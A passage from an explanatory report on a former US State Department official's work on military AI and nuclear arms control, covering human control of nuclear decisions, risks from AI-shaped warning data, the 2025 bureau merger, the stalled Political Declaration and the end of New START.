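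Beijing's account of the meeting was more general and called on the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The 2024 understanding remains closer to Dean's request because it dealt specifically with nuclear weapons.

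### Is the promise too easy to make?

It is hard to imagine a president or general secretary letting a computer decide to start a nuclear war. The three Western governments described human control as existing policy. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state was planning to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He considers automated launch one of the easier dangers to rule out. On this view, the United States made no concession in 2022 and was not asking China or Russia to make one.

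One reply is that leaders' incentives could change. Submarines and mobile launchers deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. Shanahan warns that AI could make them much easier to track, which would leave governments less sure that their weapons would survive a first strike. That would give them a reason to want a faster response, which automation could provide. It is easier to get countries to rule out such automation before any of them wants it.

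The other reply is that a promise can reassure rivals. Shanahan argues that even the suspicion that a country is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilizing. Bell defended joint statements on similar grounds. But nobody outside a government can inspect the software in its nuclear command system, so Stewart's objection to treaties that countries cannot verify also applies to a voluntary promise. The pledge probably helps more by setting a public standard, which makes automation harder to defend openly, than by reassuring rivals in a crisis.

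Nuclear command may not stay free of AI. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to it. The tools he describes process information for commanders and do not order launches, so they would not break the promise as Dean worded it, but they raise a more serious objection to that promise.

### Is a human decision enough?

A person can make the final decision and still be badly misled by the machines that supply the facts. NTI published a study of this problem, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025, six months after Dean joined the organization, though he was not an author. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, and reports a range of opinions, not a consensus. One concern that prompted the study was that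 a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient".

In the United States, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. After a warning of attack, the president might have minutes to choose from a short list of prepared options. Some of those interviewed feared that an enemy could corrupt the data behind the warning, or use fake audio or video of trusted people to make a false attack look real or a real one look false. The result could be "good decisions based on bad information". Another expert said a president could be misled even without an enemy's interference, because a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and the president might assume from its quality that experienced staff had already weighed what was in it.

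Shanahan thinks the problem extends well beyond the nuclear command system. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary intelligence networks and sensors feed into them or could. An error in one of those could pass through several others before it reached the president, who might not know that AI had been involved.

Dean had himself warned about automation bias, which is part of the problem, but he treated it as a training issue under the Declaration and did not connect it with nuclear decisions.

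The 2022 wording partly answers the objection, because it requires human involvement in the actions that inform a decision. But "involvement" is loose enough to include an analyst who believes a false alarm and passes it on.

Keeping AI out of the warning system altogether would also carry risks, because a system that correctly identified a false alarm might prevent a war. Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warnings among the technology's possible benefits, and Bell said in Geneva that AI could give leaders better information.

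Another possible reply, from the Pentagon's 2022 review, is that the president should usually have time to question the evidence. The Pentagon argued that American forces can survive a first strike, so the United States does not have to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air, and that in the "most plausible scenarios" there would be time for full deliberation. This is a good answer, but it applies only to American forces and leaves out the less plausible scenarios, where the danger is greatest. Shanahan doubts that leaders in a real crisis would have time to ask how AI had shaped the advice they received.

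The American military intends to use AI for such advice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while humans kept authority. The practical problem is therefore limiting the damage when the advice is wrong. Kimball proposes regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure looks like the easiest of these to start with, because a government can require it of its own staff without the "willing partner" that Dean said arms control needed.

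## What has become of his post and his work since he left government?

Dean left the State Department on 5 May 2025. In July the department abolished the bureau he had been running. New START expired the following February, leaving the treaty's joint commission with nothing to do. The Political Declaration still exists, but American work on it has stopped.

### Fifteen weeks as acting head

Little is on record about what Dean did during his second period in charge. The announcement of his appointment at NTI described nothing he did in those weeks, and he does not appear to have given a speech or signed a public document during them. This is not surprising for a career official looking after a bureau until a new administration appoints its own people.

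On 4 February 2025 President Trump ordered the secretary of state to review every treaty the United States had joined and recommend within 180 days whether to leave any of them, according to Kimball's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (2025). The bureau handled arms control treaties, so it presumably had to contribute to the review. On 22 April Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan that would end the bureau's separate existence. Dean left 13 days later. His reasons are not public, and it is unclear who ran the bureau between then and the merger.

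### The merger

Rubio wanted to cut the department's US-based staff by 15 percent and reduce its bureaus and offices from 734 to 602. His plan combined ADS with the nonproliferation bureau under one Assistant Secretary instead of two. It also put the Under Secretary above that post in charge of the counterterrorism bureau, the narcotics and law enforcement bureau, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats.

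The merger took effect in July 2025 and abolished the Assistant Secretary post that Dean had twice filled temporarily. Christopher Yeaw now heads the combined Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno, a former head of Dean's bureau, called the merger "long overdue" in his March 2026 Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, and said the two old bureaus had often been at odds.

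Rubio's plan largely restored the State Department's 2005 arrangement. Arms control had its own agency from 1961 until 1999, when the Clinton administration folded it into the department. Kimball recounts that the Bush administration merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005, and that the Obama administration moved several of the merged bureau's offices into what became AVC in 2010.

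In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, Schwartz and Wier (2025) thought the merger made sense but disliked the rest of the plan, including the staff cuts. Both had been deputy assistant secretaries at the department. They pointed out that each bureau had offices working on biological weapons and on multilateral nuclear affairs, a division that was hard to explain to foreign diplomats. They did not think losing an Assistant Secretary would hold back arms control, because the real obstacle was that Russia and China did not want to negotiate seriously.

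They also hoped that a larger portfolio would give the Under Secretary more influence in a department where regional officials and special envoys often prevailed. As an example, they cited the Biden administration's decision, in its last days, to take three Indian nuclear entities off an export control list although India had not opened them to international inspection. They argued that a stronger Under Secretary might have prevented it.

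Current and former officials told Kimball that the merger would probably weaken the government's work on arms control. They said fewer senior people would have time for it, and the department could lose hard-to-replace specialists to cuts and retirements. Schwartz and Wier shared some of this concern, and they thought funding and staff would matter more than the number of bureaus. The Under Secretary's office was the smallest of its kind in 2024, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger.

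Their point about Russia is convincing for New START, since Moscow would have stayed away from the commission however the State Department was organized. It is less convincing for military AI, where dozens of governments were willing to meet and someone in Washington had to organize the meetings. The early results DiNanno listed for ACN also came mostly from the nonproliferation side: agreements on civilian nuclear power, more than 100 diplomatic requests to stop shipments that could help build missiles, and twice as many visa denials to protect sensitive technology. He gave no staff numbers for the new bureau.

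### Which office handles military AI?

The Bureau of Emerging Threats now leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security, according to DiNanno. It also covers cyberspace, outer space, quantum computing and undersea cables. Its AI work includes promoting American AI security abroad and "imposing costs on adversaries" who use AI maliciously.

The new bureau's job differs from the one the department gave ADS in 2023, which included promoting norms of responsible behavior for AI. The Declaration covers how a country's own armed forces should use AI, while the new bureau focuses mainly on how adversaries use it. DiNanno did not mention the Declaration when he described either bureau. Emerging Threats is the bureau most likely to handle it, but the department does not seem to have publicly assigned it to anyone.

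Dean's old bureau tried to get governments to agree on how their armies would use AI. Its successor, ACN, has a different AI project. In a speech at the UN in September 2025, Trump called for stronger enforcement of the ban on biological weapons, and DiNanno said ACN was trying to build the AI system the president wanted for verifying compliance.

### The Political Declaration

Washington had not withdrawn the Declaration by June 2026, but the document seemed to be getting little attention, according to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026). The plenary meetings and working groups stopped with the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The second plenary, due that year, therefore seems never to have taken place. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) still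 described the American effort as suspended.

The latest available count of endorsing states is still the 55 of May 2024. A few more may have joined before the work stopped.

Those governments can still do what they promised, such as testing their military software and training the people who use it, without American permission. But because there are no inspections, the meetings were the main occasion for members to compare what they had done. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest that REAIM, a separate series of international summits on military AI, could take over the Declaration's work of helping countries build expertise.

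US military policy has also changed. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and permits "any lawful use". The Declaration's measures on testing, training and bias were mostly good practice that the law did not clearly require, so a policy that requires only lawful use omits much of what they covered. The Pentagon may still take these measures under its older directives, but it is no longer asking other countries to take them.

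### The United States at the summits

In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, a cause it had previously supported. It argued that the resolution could lead to centralized global control over AI and American forces, and that it would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The resolution passed and set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. Russia had also voted no but sent a delegation, and China, which had voted yes, used the talks to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, according to Just Security.

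American diplomats attended the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but in much smaller numbers than at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Horowitz and Kahn report that 35 countries endorsed the closing document, down from about 60 at each of the first two summits. The United States and China did not endorse it. Several attendees said that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Kenya plans to host the next summit in April 2027. Washington has not rejected the summits as firmly as it has rejected a role for the UN.

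American policy on autonomous weapons has changed less. In November 2026 the United States still opposed binding rules and favored voluntary guidelines, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Stewart had also argued against a treaty, but she could point to the Declaration as an alternative that the United States was working on. Without that alternative, the American position looks more like opposition to any measures, including voluntary ones.

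The US and Chinese governments seem more willing to deal with military AI in talks between their leaders than in a text negotiated by dozens of countries. China refused to support the Seoul summit's document in September 2024, mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, yet two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control those decisions. No nuclear-armed state supported a Mexican resolution at the UN in October 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. But a year later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters story in Defense News.

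### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed one extension, which the Biden administration used in 2021. DiNanno told senators that he would have opposed another one anyway, because the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

The second complaint dates from the ratification fight that Dean worked on. Senator Jim Risch wanted the Senate to acknowledge the link between short-range and long-range weapons. Opponents of his amendment replied that New START would prepare the way for limits on short-range weapons. DiNanno was right that those limits never came, but letting the treaty expire did not produce them either. He also blamed the treaty for enabling China's nuclear buildup, which is harder to establish because China had its own reasons to want more weapons.

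Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits informally, but Washington had not replied by the time the treaty expired, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Trump posted that day that American experts should work on a new and better treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that no negotiations were under way.

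In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), two arms control specialists discussed a press report that Trump's envoys had reached an informal deal with the Russians in Abu Dhabi. Both countries would stay within New START's limits for six months while they began to discuss a new treaty. If the deal existed, it would have expired in August unless renewed.

Such a promise is much weaker than the treaty. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) explains that even the treaty limited only deployed warheads. Some of those in reserve could go back on missiles. Jeffrey Lewis gave the example of American submarines, which had 24 missile tubes until the navy disabled four on each one to comply with the treaty. He thought the navy could reverse this fairly easily, and without inspections Russia would not know whether it had. The two sides would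 also have no agreed definition of a deployed weapon.

DiNanno said in March that the United States was talking to other nuclear-armed states and had made significant progress, but needed "active and willing partners", much as Dean had said two years earlier. On 20 July, Woolf (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that no binding limits had replaced New START and that nobody was negotiating any. She proposed that the nuclear powers start by reissuing their past statements on the dangers of unrestrained competition.

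### Dean at NTI

Dean runs NTI's Global Nuclear Policy Program, which tries to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce the risk that anyone will use them. His staff brief Congress, publish policy proposals and organize meetings with foreign officials and experts. NTI's job advertisement, *Senior Program Officer/Director, Global Nuclear Policy Program (GNPP)*, describes these meetings as the "tough and detailed conversations governments aren't having".

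NTI's profile of Dean lists one paper, *Amplifying Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Leadership*. These zones are regions whose countries have agreed by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out. The paper recommends ways to make the zones more resilient and to improve cooperation within and between them. It is unclear from the listing whether Dean wrote the paper, contributed to it or oversaw it as head of the program.

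He also appears on the staff pages of the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, which works with other countries on technical ways to check security agreements. He is listed there as a former PDAS, with no position at Sandia and no mention of NTI. The entry still describes him as a career member of the government's senior service, so it is at least partly out of date. He may have advised the center or joined one of its projects, but the entry is not good evidence that he works there.

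Dean has said little in public about AI since leaving government, and he does not seem to have published anything on China, Russia or the end of New START. But he has kept working on some of the same problems. NTI reported that he was in Beijing on 9 and 10 November 2026 with NTI staff and former American officials for talks with Chinese experts and former officials. The talks were the third round of a dialogue on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government examines its nuclear weapon systems for weaknesses that could lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorized launch. The participants worked on principles for such reviews and compared views on how AI could create new risks. Everyone took part in a personal capacity, and NTI's account does not quote Dean.

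A thorough review might find the kind of fault in a warning system that Dean's 2024 statement on human control did not address. A government can also conduct such a review without a rival's agreement and without sharing the findings with that rival.
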